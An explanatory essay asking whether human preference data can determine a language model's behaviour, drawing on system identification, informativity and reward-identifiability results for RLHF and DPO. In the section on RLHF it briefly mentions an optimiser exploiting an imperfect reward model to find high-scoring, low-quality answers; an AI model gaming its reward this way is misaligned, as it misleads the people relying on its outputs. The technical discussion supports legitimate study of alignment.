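# Can human feedback data determine intended model behaviour?

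## How data determine a system, and what human feedback records

Preference learning is a family of methods that use human judgements to shape an AI model's behaviour. People compare two of the model's outputs, usually answers to the same request, and mark the better one. Training then adjusts the model so that answers like the marked ones become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the approach as a central framework for making large language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind chatbots) behave as people want.

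The judgements cover a tiny part of the requests such a model can receive and the replies it can produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible replies of ten fragments, and a feedback dataset compares a few of them for a limited number of requests. The model still has to answer every other request. If the feedback determines how it should answer them, collecting feedback is a way to control behaviour in general. If not, its behaviour on the unjudged requests comes from something else, such as its earlier training or the details of the optimiser, and good marks on the judged requests are weak evidence of how it will behave on the rest.

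Control engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They feed inputs to a machine whose inner workings they do not know, record the outputs, and ask what they can learn about the machine from these records. The field, called system identification since 1956, has exact conditions for when the records determine a single answer.

### Model class, data and consistent set

*Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung's overview of the field, starts from a model class, the set of candidate descriptions from which the engineer selects one using the data. The engineer picks this set before looking at the data, and may pick the wrong one. Ljung's example is an immersion heater in a tank of water, with voltage as the input and water temperature as the output. An engineer who considers only linear relations between the two will fail, because the heating depends on electrical power, which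 is proportional to the square of the voltage. The true system then lies outside the model class, which is called misspecification.

We assume for now that the class contains the true system. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) defines the consistent set as all the systems in the class that could have generated the data. Further analysis of the same data therefore cannot distinguish between the members of this set.

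A small regression shows how such a set can stay large. An output y depends on two inputs:

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

In the linear system y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the true coefficients are θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 3, and there is no noise. If x₁ equals x₂ in every experiment, every measurement satisfies y = 5x₁, and the data determine only the sum θ₁ + θ₂ = 5. The pairs (2, 3), (5, 0) and (−100, 105) all fit perfectly, and a million more measurements with x₁ = x₂ would not rule out any of them.

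As long as the two inputs stay equal, this does no harm, since all the candidates make the same predictions. But if somebody sets x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the three candidates predict 2, 5 and −100. Fitting software gives no warning of this. A least-squares program with a slight penalty on large coefficients will return roughly 2.5 for each coefficient, which looks like a finding, but the even split comes from the penalty and not from the measurements. One experiment at (1, 0) would have determined both coefficients.

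Hjalmarsson (2009), in *System Identification of Complex and Structured Systems*, gives a similar example of a system whose output is a weighted sum of the last n inputs, plus noise. If the engineer holds the input constant, the data determine only the sum of the n weights. If the application needs only that sum (the "static gain", or long-run response to a steady input), the constant input is the better experiment, because it estimates the sum with one nth of the variance that a randomly varying input of the same power gives. Hjalmarsson concludes that an experiment should reveal the properties that matter for the application and may conceal the rest. A large consistent set is therefore a problem only if its members differ in properties that matter for the intended use.

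### Could any data decide, do these data decide, and how closely?

Engineers separate three questions that everyday talk about "enough data" runs together.

Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one candidate, or only candidates that are equivalent for the purpose. Bazanella, Gevers and Bombois, in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for uniqueness of the minimum*, give an example of a system with two parameters, a and b, that enter its equation symmetrically. Swapping their values changes nothing measurable, so no experiment can determine which value belongs to which parameter. The ambiguity is harmless because both versions make identical predictions. According to the paper, engineers once used "identifiable" to mean that the whole problem had a unique solution. They later reserved the word for the model structure alone, after noticing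 that a user chooses the model structure and the experiment separately and can get either one wrong.

Persistent excitation requires the inputs used in an experiment to vary in every direction needed to tell the candidates apart. The inputs in the regression above do not, although the coefficients would be identifiable with freer inputs. For systems that evolve over time, the definition must also account for the sequence in which inputs arrive. Cao and Wang (2025), in *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals*, state the standard definition, which stacks the input sequence in L rows, each shifted one step from the row above. A single input signal is persistently exciting of order L if no row is a combination of the others. The sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 gives the identical rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so it reaches only order one. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so it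 reaches order two. *Fundamental Properties*, a set of lecture slides from the Swedish technical university KTH, gives the extremes. A step input, which jumps once and then stays constant, is exciting of order one however long it lasts, while white noise is exciting of every order.

The boundary between these two questions depends on what counts as a "kind" of data. If someone has wired both inputs of the regression to a single dial, then x₁ = x₂ in every experiment the equipment allows, and the problem is a limit of the whole method rather than a poor choice of inputs. Similarly, in human feedback, whether a question is impossible to settle from comparisons or just hasn't been settled yet depends on which comparisons people can make.

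Noise limits how precisely the coefficients can be estimated from a finite set of measurements. If the two inputs alternate between (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01), they differ, so the excitation condition holds and unlimited data would determine both coefficients. But each measurement carries very little information about the difference θ₁ − θ₂. With ordinary random noise, learning the difference as accurately as the sum takes 10,000 times as many measurements. The information matrix describes how precisely a set of measurements determines the unknown parameters in each direction. A classical inequality, which Ljung places at the core of the field, shows that no unbiased estimator can be more precise than this matrix allows. When x₁ always equals x₂, the matrix contains zero information in the direction that raises θ₁ and lowers θ₂ by the same amount.

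More data of the same sort therefore fix a lack of precision, but not a lack of excitation. A lack of identifiability remains even with better-chosen data of the same kind.

### When partial knowledge is enough

Often nobody needs to know the whole system. Suppose a reliable judge says that answer A beats answer B and that A beats answer C. The best of the three is A. The order of B and C is still open, and for someone who only wants the best answer it does not matter. (This took some luck. Had A lost both comparisons, the judge would have had to compare B with C.)

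In *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make this idea exact for a broad class of planning problems, in which a planner minimises a cost that is a weighted sum with unknown weights. Their example is a city that wants the cheapest subway route between two points and can pay for engineering studies of individual stretches. If both points lie in the north, studies of the far south would waste money. Bennouna and colleagues prove that a dataset suffices for the best decision exactly when, together with what the planner already knew, it captures every direction of the cost that could change the optimal solution.

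The corresponding notion in control theory is informativity. Van Waarde and colleagues call data informative for a property if every system in the consistent set has that property. The true system is in the set, so it must have the property too, even if nobody ever finds out which member it is. The condition is stricter for designing a controller (the rule that chooses the next input from the current state), because there must be a single controller that achieves the goal for every system in the set.

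That demand for a single controller is a real constraint. Take a system whose next state is ax + bu, where x is the current state, u is the input, and a and b are unknown numbers. One measurement, starting from x = 0 with input 1, gives a next state of 1. This is enough to determine that b = 1, but a could still be any number. For each value of a, there is a controller that stabilises the system, meaning it makes the state die away over time. But no proportional controller (one that sets the input to a fixed multiple of the state) works for both a = 1 and a = −1, so knowing that each candidate has a solution is of little use to someone who has to build one device.

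Data fully identify a system when no other system fits them. For a linear system with n state variables and m inputs, the recorded states and inputs can be stacked into a matrix with n + m rows and one column per measurement. Van Waarde and colleagues show that noise-free data identify the system if and only if this matrix has rank n + m, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. The regression with x₁ = x₂ fails this test because its two rows are the same.

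Their more surprising result is that stabilising a system can take less data than this. Suppose the only experiment on the earlier system, ax + bu, starts at x = 1 and applies the input −1, and the next state is 0. Then a − b = 0, so a and b are equal, but their common value could be anything. With the controller u = −x, the next state is ax − bx, which is zero whatever that value is. The controller therefore works for every candidate system, even though the data don't identify the true one. It works because it only combines states and inputs in the proportion that the experiment tried, so the system's unknown response to other combinations doesn't matter. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example with two state variables, one input and two recorded steps, one step fewer than the rank test requires. A two-parameter family of systems fits the records, and a single controller stabilises every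 system in it.

The linear quadratic regulator, the standard form of optimal control, is the controller with the lowest total cost, where large states and large inputs both add to the cost. In the example with a = b, let the cost of each step be x² + u². If the common value is 0.1, the state almost vanishes by itself and the best controller is u = −0.01x, which is close to doing nothing. At a common value of 1 the best controller is about u = −0.62x, and at 10 it is about u = −0.995x. The single measurement fits all three values, so it is enough to find a controller that works but not the best one. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that this holds for linear systems in general. Except in a degenerate case where the best action is to do nothing, data that yield the optimal regulator also identify the system completely.

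In the subway example and with answers A, B and C, the best choice needed less than full knowledge because the options were limited in number. A planner choosing among a limited number of routes will keep the same route when conditions change slightly. The regulator's best setting, however, is a number on a continuous scale, so it changes whenever the system does.

All of this assumes exact measurements. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023), a later overview by the same group, extends the method to noisy data by assuming a limit on the noise. The consistent set then grows but stays bounded in the useful cases.

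### What a comparison records

In preference learning, each data point consists of a request, two answers, and a label marking which answer a person preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

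The label does not include the user's reason for preferring the second answer. That answer was more up to date, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the label would be the same whichever of these qualities led to the choice.

To get from labels to something a computer can optimise, researchers usually assume that a reward function lies behind them: a numerical score r for each answer to each request. The Bradley–Terry model, named after a statistical paper of 1952, links scores to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

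P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. An answer that leads by one point is preferred 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points 95% of the time. The formula therefore allows for people being inconsistent, but less so when the scores are further apart. It uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction, and the zero point of the scale has no meaning. Other changes to the reward also leave every prediction the same, and such changes are called invariances.

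The reward model is a learned estimate of this function. Developers typically take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word fragment, with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest form, described by Liu and colleagues, the language model turns a request and an answer into a long list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 (2019) and 12,288 in GPT-3 (2020). Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

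This form closely resembles the regression above, except that the inputs are now the differences between the features of the two answers, and the output is a choice between them. If the more accurate answer in every compared pair is also longer by a matching amount, the labels determine only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general limit. When the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the reward model is flexible enough, training on unlimited data recovers the correct preference probabilities for the pairs that the data compare, but the theorem does not guarantee this for other pairs.

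### From labels to behaviour

A reward model only scores answers, but developers want a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each answer to each request. Here, the policy is the language model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains this policy in three steps. First, developers train the model to imitate answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between the model's answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

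Left to itself, the last step tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect estimate, and an optimiser that pushes hard enough will find answers with high scores and low quality. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is normally the model as it stood after the imitation step. The policy π should maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and τ sets the price of moving. This is a little like the controller that stays within combinations the experiment tried, in that it discourages the policy from wandering off to answers about which the reward model has little evidence. But it does not forbid them, and the reference policy may itself give answers that nobody has compared.

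The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. For each request, the reference policy's probability for each answer is multiplied by e^(r/τ), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. RLHF therefore shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, rather than putting all of it on the single best one.

If the reference policy gives answers A, B and C a probability of one third each, τ is 1, and the scores are 2, 1 and 0, then the best policy gives A about 67%, B 24% and C 9%. Swapping the scores of B and C swaps their percentages, but the labels "A beats B" and "A beats C" remain likely. These comparisons are therefore enough to identify the best answer but not the best RLHF policy. Two reward functions lead to the same policy only if, for each request, they differ by a constant across all the answers that the reference policy could give. In this respect RLHF resembles the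 linear quadratic regulator more than the subway, because finding the exact optimum requires knowing nearly everything about the reward function.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), leaves out the separate reward model. It turns the formula for the best policy around. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the policy:

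r(A) = τ log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + a constant that depends only on the request

Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant, because the formula depends only on differences between rewards. The formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning, by making the recorded choices probable.

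DPO uses the same comparison data in a different calculation. Each comparison gives evidence only about how the ratio π/π₀ for one answer compares with the ratio for the other. Suppose the ratio for A becomes four times the ratio for B. Training may have doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, or it may have left A unchanged and cut B to a quarter, with the freed probability going to answers outside the comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* lists as an open question how the resulting policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs, compared with one trained on an explicit reward model.

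### How far the likeness goes

The parts of the two problems correspond as follows.

| | System identification | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter chooses | Input | Query: a request with two answers |
| What comes back | Output | Label: the preferred answer |
| What lies behind the data | System | Reward function |
| What somebody builds from it | Controller | Policy |

The Bradley–Terry model gives every choice a nonzero probability, so any reward function could have produced any finite set of labels, and the consistent set would never shrink. For comparisons, the term "consistent set" must therefore mean either the reward functions that would remain if each query were repeated without limit, or those that the labels do not rule out at a chosen confidence level.

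A more serious difference is that the labeller is a person. The law governing a motor stays the same from day to day and exists whether or not the engineer has thought of it. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, while the standard formula treats them all as one source with one reward function. That function may not exist. Engineers worry whether their model class contains the true system, but with human feedback it is also unclear what the true system would be: the average person's preferences, each user's own, or some compromise between groups.

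The other difference is who chooses the inputs. An engineer chooses them to learn about the machine, but in RLHF the model in training often supplies the answers that people compare, so the queries reflect its current behaviour. Cao and Wang show that when a fixed feedback controller generates all the inputs, the data fail the rank test, because each input is a fixed function of the state and adds no new information. For example, however long the controller u = −x runs on the system with a = b, the records will show that it works but not the common value of a and b, so they cannot show whether a better controller exists.

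The warning applies less strongly to language models, because they draw their answers at random. Two answers to the same request usually differ, which provides some excitation. But the variation is limited to answers the model is already likely to give. If a model never refuses bluntly, comparisons between its answers will not show what people think of blunt refusals.

### What "pin down" can mean

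People may mean any of three things when they ask whether feedback determines a model's behaviour, and the same dataset can determine it in one sense but not another.

One possible aim is to recover the reward function, which corresponds to identification. The evidence is most clearly discouraging for this aim. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, for both Bradley–Terry fitting and DPO, comparisons identify differences in reward, up to a choice of scale conventions, and only over the range of answers that the comparisons cover. It adds that RLHF can still produce useful policies. These limits on identification matter a great deal to anyone who wants to read the learned reward as a statement of what people value, but may not matter to a developer who only wants a better chatbot.

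They may want the best policy on familiar inputs, meaning requests and answers like those in the data, which is more achievable. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a correct policy is possible even when the reward estimate is imperfect, and links this to how clear the preferences are. If A leads B by a wide margin, moderate errors in both scores leave A ahead. Reaching the exact optimum of the RLHF objective requires more accurate scores, as the example with 67%, 24% and 9% shows. However, a policy close to the optimum is good enough for most purposes, and small errors in the reward then do limited damage.

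Or they may want a guarantee of acceptable behaviour everywhere, including on requests unlike any in the data. In informativity terms, this requires a single policy whose behaviour is acceptable under every reward function consistent with the data. Some preference-learning theorists already take this approach. For example, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first works out all the rewards that would produce the same comparisons, then examines what can still be guaranteed despite the ambiguity.

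This goal is easier than the others in that behaviour need only be acceptable, not the best, but much harder in that it must be acceptable everywhere, including where there are no data. Control engineers can meet it because, once they assume that a system is linear, they can use a handful of measurements near one state to infer something about every other state, however distant. Nobody has a comparable assumption for human preferences over text. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, which no one has compared with anything. The labels are consistent with reward functions that rate D far above A and with others that rate it as a disaster. No one can then guarantee, from the labels alone, that a policy that sometimes gives D is acceptable. A developer can make sure that the policy never gives D, or can assume that people would judge D much as they judged some similar answer, in which case the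 guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

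## What unlimited comparisons leave undetermined

Even if labellers answered any comparison any number of times, and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, some ambiguity about the reward function would remain. Whether it matters depends mostly on how the reward function will be used.

### A free constant for each request

With language models, a labeller normally compares two answers to the same request. Call the request x and the answers A and B. Now take any function C(x) that depends on the request alone, and add it to the reward of every answer to that request. The difference between the two rewards becomes

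[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a request leaves every choice probability unchanged. The constant can be different for every request. Someone could add 100 points to all answers about tax law and subtract 100 from all answers about cooking, and no number of comparisons between answers to the same request would reveal the change.

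The undetermined constants don't change which answer to the tax question, or to any other request, is best. They don't change the RLHF policy either, because its formula rescales the probabilities separately for each request, so a factor common to all the answers cancels. Nor do they affect the ranking of whole models. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that two reward functions rank all possible language models in the same order by total expected reward exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each request. Every model has to answer every request, so the constants add the same total to each model's score.

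Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, which matters when a developer uses the level of the reward. For example, a developer might want the model to pass a question to a human whenever its best answer scores below zero. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, face this problem when they train a policy to serve one group of users while guaranteeing a minimum average reward to a second, protected group. Adding constants to the second group's rewards changes its measured welfare without changing any labels, so the minimum is meaningful only if the zero point is fixed in some other way. Requiring the new policy to beat the reference policy by some margin avoids the problem, because both policies answer the same requests and the constants cancel. As they point out, though, this is a different constraint. A group that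 fared badly under the reference policy could get the promised improvement and still fare badly.

Comparing scores across requests fails for the same reason. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a program. A reward model trained on it might still score a poem at 7 and a program at 3. That gap has no basis in the labels, and anyone who used such scores to pick the worst answers for human review would partly be sorting by topic.

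### A test for whether the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this distinction into a general test. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data that it would produce with unlimited sampling. They treat an application as a function g, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the user wants from it, for example an optimal policy. The data are good enough for the application if, for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂,

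f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The test requires that any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result under g. Comparisons between answers to the same request pass if g returns the best answer to each request, but fail if g returns the list of requests whose best answer scores above zero. The test resembles informativity, which also allows the true system to remain unknown as long as this doesn't affect the result.

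The framework also implies that if a quantity is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is everything calculated from it. This rule settles many cases, including one below about people who judge decisions instead of outcomes.

### Comparing fragments and comparing whole runs

Most of these results concern tasks with many steps, such as a robot's or a software agent's. At each step, the agent takes action a in state s, moves to state s′, and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is any finite piece of a run. The value of either is the sum of its rewards, with each reward weighted γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The labeller sees two trajectories or fragments and chooses between them with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these sums.

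Skalse and colleagues show that if the labeller can compare any two fragments, unlimited labels determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The proof uses comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, which has a value of zero because nothing happens in it. If the labeller prefers the step with probability p, its reward is log(p / (1 − p)), so a step preferred 73% of the time has a reward of about 1. The labels therefore also determine the zero point of the reward scale. Only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined, which hardly matters while those steps stay impossible. The weakness is that the result depends on comparisons with an empty fragment, and it isn't clear how a person should decide whether one second of a robot's movement is better than no movement and no time at all.

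Comparisons of whole trajectories leave more undetermined. They cannot detect potential shaping, a change to the reward that moves credit from one step to another. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for states where a run ends. It then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′.

For example, suppose a robot starts at S and can reach the exit through room B or room C, with γ = ½. Room B has a potential of 4, and every other state has a potential of zero.

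| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to B | 0 | 2 |
| B to exit | 4 | 0 |
| S to C | 1 | 1 |
| C to exit | 0 | 0 |

The route through B is worth 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 under the original reward and 2 + ½ × 0 = 2 under the shaped reward. The route through C is worth 1 under both, so a labeller who compares complete routes picks B 73% of the time under either reward. In general, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so comparing complete routes cannot reveal shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. Comparing only the first steps would reveal the difference here, because a labeller would choose "S to B" over "S to C" 27% of the time under the original reward and 73% under the shaped one.

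Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment, so it doesn't matter for finding the best policy. But it does matter for anyone who reads the reward function as an account of what people want. Under the original reward, the goal is to leave the building and room B is only on the way, while under the shaped reward the goal is to reach room B.

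Comparisons of whole runs also don't determine the rewards of steps that no run from the permitted starting states can reach. This causes no problems unless the agent is started from another state.

### Why mistakes are informative

For learning how much better one outcome is than another, a labeller who sometimes makes mistakes is more useful than one who never does.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action, which always yields a reward of 0, and a risky action, which is equally likely to yield a loss of 10 or a win. The agent should take the risky action if the win is worth 11, because the average reward is then 0.5, but not if the win is worth 9, because the average is then −0.5. In both cases, a labeller who sees the outcomes and makes no mistakes will rank the win above the safe outcome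 and the safe outcome above the loss. Since the labels are identical, no number of them can determine which action is right.

A Bradley–Terry labeller occasionally slips, and picks the safe outcome over the win. This happens about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. With unlimited data these two rates are easy to tell apart, and the best action follows. (With any realistic budget they are not, but that is a problem of precision and not of identifiability.)

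Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity of most data sources they catalogue does no harm to someone who wants an optimal policy for the environment in which the data arose. Error-free comparisons are the notable exception. They always leave the scale of the reward undetermined, and in some environments comparisons of fragments also leave open any distortion that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. Having people compare gambles directly could remove some of this ambiguity. If the labeller can say whether a fifty-fifty chance of winning or losing is better than the safe outcome, that answer identifies the right action. Error-free choices between such lotteries over whole runs determine the reward except for its scale, potential shaping of the kind above, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

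Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend very heavily on the structure of the errors. If the true curve is not Bradley–Terry, log(p / (1 − p)) gives the wrong rewards. But some of the results still hold without that exact curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the probability of preferring one answer is an unknown increasing function of the difference in reward, and that this function is the same for all requests and answers.

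Suppose that people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Whatever the curve, the two gaps in reward must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. The rate at which people prefer A to C therefore gives the curve's value at double the original gap. That rate would be 88% for the Bradley–Terry curve and 89% for one based on the normal distribution. Kallus proves that the labels determine the reward up to one overall scale and a constant for each request, provided that each request has at least three answers and the comparisons are rich enough to form such chains for gaps of all sizes.

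The lost scale of the reward matters if the developer penalises movement away from the reference policy with a fixed weight τ, as in the formula for RLHF, because doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving τ. It does not matter if the developer instead sets a fixed limit on how far the policy may move.

The curve relating the gap in reward to people's error rate doesn't have to be logistic, but it has to be the same for every comparison. If people make more mistakes on long technical answers than on short ones with the same gap in reward, a high error rate could mean either that two answers are close in quality or that they are hard to read.

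### Where summed reward fails

Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge fragments by their summed reward. In the mathematical part of their case, they describe three situations in which even unlimited labels based on summed reward do not determine the optimal policies.

Error-free labels can leave the best policy undetermined, as in the gamble. This can also happen without chance. Suppose an agent can quit at once for a penalty of 10, or finish properly in two steps with a penalty of 4 each. Finishing is better, with a total penalty of 8. If the penalty is 6 per step, the total is 12 and quitting is better. An error-free labeller who compares single steps prefers the ordinary step to quitting in both cases, so the labels are the same even though the best policy has changed.

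A more common situation is a task whose length depends on what the agent does. Knox and colleagues assume that the two fragments in each comparison have the same length. Without discounting, adding a constant to the reward of every step then raises both sums by the same amount, so it changes no preference, with or without errors. Yet it can change which policy is best. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best policy is to head for the exit, but adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the best policy becomes wandering around forever.

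This is consistent with the theorem that comparisons of fragments determine everything, because Skalse and colleagues let the labeller compare fragments of different lengths, including empty ones. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change a comparison when one fragment is longer than the other. The same labeller with the same reward function can therefore settle the agent's goal or leave it completely open, depending on whether the interface shows only clips of equal length.

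The remaining case is comparisons of single steps when the learner doesn't know the discount factor γ. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now, and another gives nothing now but leads to a reward of 3 on the next step. The second action is better if γ is 0.9 and worse if γ is 0.2. Labels on the immediate rewards are the same for both values, so they don't determine which action is better. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use fragments of length one, so this case arises in practice. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming γ is known.

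### Judging decisions by regret

As an alternative, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a fragment were. They measure this by regret. For one step,

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect after taking action a there. A perfect decision has zero regret, even if it turns out badly. The regret of a fragment is the sum over its steps, and the labeller tends to prefer the fragment with less regret. One of the paper's illustrations compares a car that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash with a car that is still unscratched but is speeding straight at the wall. The second car has the higher summed reward, but the first has less regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

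Regret-based labels determine the optimal policies because regret is never negative, and a fragment has zero regret exactly when all its decisions are optimal. Unlimited labels reveal the ranking of all fragments, so the top-ranked fragments are exactly the optimal ones. The actions in those fragments are all the optimal actions in every state, which gives the full set of optimal policies. This argument holds with or without labelling errors, as long as people prefer the fragment with less regret more than half the time. It also covers the case where a constant is added to the reward at every step, because a constant that changes the best policy also changes which decisions have zero regret.

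The theorem assumes that labellers can judge regret, which requires them to recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. In effect, the labels already contain the answer, and the theorem guarantees that a learner can extract it. The assumption is reasonable for parking a car, but much less so for tasks in which people hope the machine will outperform them.

Knox and colleagues also tested which model better matches real people's preferences. They recruited subjects on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface. Each subject then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing subjects who had not understood the task, including any who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers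 had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Each model's score was its average log loss on preferences it was not trained on, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the choice a person actually made. Summed reward scored 0.62 (about 54%) and regret scored 0.57 (about 57%). Regret is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

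The resulting policies differed less than the theory might suggest. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. But the summed-reward model reached this level only after Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moves at random. It also failed catastrophically in tasks of variable length unless they added a workaround for the free constant. Resolving the ambiguity therefore took better-chosen queries and an extra assumption. Their subjects had also learned the true reward function beforehand, which no one can arrange for human values in general.

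### Using the reward in a different environment

An agent often uses a reward function outside the environment that produced the data. For example, a robot may learn in a simulator and then work in a factory where things slip and break at different rates.

Suppose an action has a good outcome half the time and a bad one otherwise. The true reward is 10 for the good outcome and 0 for the bad one, so the action is worth 5 on average. A reward function that gives −90 to the good outcome and 100 to the bad one also makes it worth 5. In an environment where the good outcome occurs 90% of the time, the action is worth 9 under the true reward and −71 under the other.

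The −71 could have been any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever values we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function matches the old averages and produces exactly those values in the new environment. Matching the old average puts one condition on the rewards of the outcomes and matching the new value puts another, and both can hold at once because the probabilities differ. If the data reveal only averages, the learned reward is therefore unconstrained wherever the dynamics have changed.

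The theorem applies to any data that one can calculate from Q values (the expected total reward after each action), including demonstrations by a perfect or slightly erratic expert. Comparisons based on summed reward are safer because the labeller sees which outcome occurred. Comparing a good run with a bad run reveals that the good outcome is better by 10. But these comparisons also provide no information about outcomes that were impossible in the old environment.

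Preferences based on regret have no such protection. Regret is a difference between Q values, so by the rule about lost information it is ambiguous in the same way they are. In the gamble, as Knox and colleagues observe, an error-free labeller who judges by regret is indifferent between winning and losing after taking the risk, because the decision was the same. Such labels show whether the gamble is right at the present odds, but not at other odds. Labels based on regret are thus the more reliable kind for finding the best policy in one environment, but in the worst case less reliable for moving to another.

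All of this assumes that the reward can depend on the state that follows the action. If it depends only on the current state and the action, the theorem no longer applies, because reward can't be shifted between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction is an assumption about the reward and may not be justified. A chatbot's reward usually depends only on the request and the answer, so the theorem doesn't formally cover it. But a labeller who marks medical advice as good because most readers would follow it safely has already averaged over what happens next, and the average could differ with different readers.

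One proposed remedy is to combine data from several environments. In the example, the first environment shows that the two rewards average 5 at odds of 50:50. If data from a second environment show that they average 9 at odds of 90:10, the rewards must be 10 and 0. Each new environment adds an equation unless its odds are a mixture of odds already seen. This is the persistent excitation requirement again, with environments in place of inputs.

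Skalse and colleagues recommend this approach, and credit it to Amin, Singh and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021). They expect less from combining different kinds of data within one environment, because most kinds have similar ambiguities. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Cao and colleagues study demonstrations by a slightly random expert whose reward depends only on state and action. In that setting, potential shaping is the main ambiguity. The bonus that shaping gives an action depends on where the action tends to lead, so a bonus that has no effect on the expert's behaviour under one set of dynamics can change it under another. The approach assumes that the expert has the same reward function in every environment and knows how each one works.

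### Order and strength of preference

The question of whether errors measure the strength of a preference has led to a dispute about what data to collect. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the usual comparisons are the wrong kind of data, because they record which answer is better but not by how much. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one request, an improvement worth 100 points. Model B has slightly better style on two other requests, worth 0.2 points each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, even though model A is far better overall.

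Their theorem states that no training method that uses only the order of answers can always select the best available model. The proof uses two models that differ on two requests, with each model better on one of them. Two developers could agree about which answer to each request is better but disagree about which request matters more. They would supply identical labels, so any such method would give them both the same model, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

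If a model could give the best answer to every request, knowing how people rank the answers would be enough. The strength of their preferences matters because training involves trade-offs, both from the limits of the network and from the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it started.

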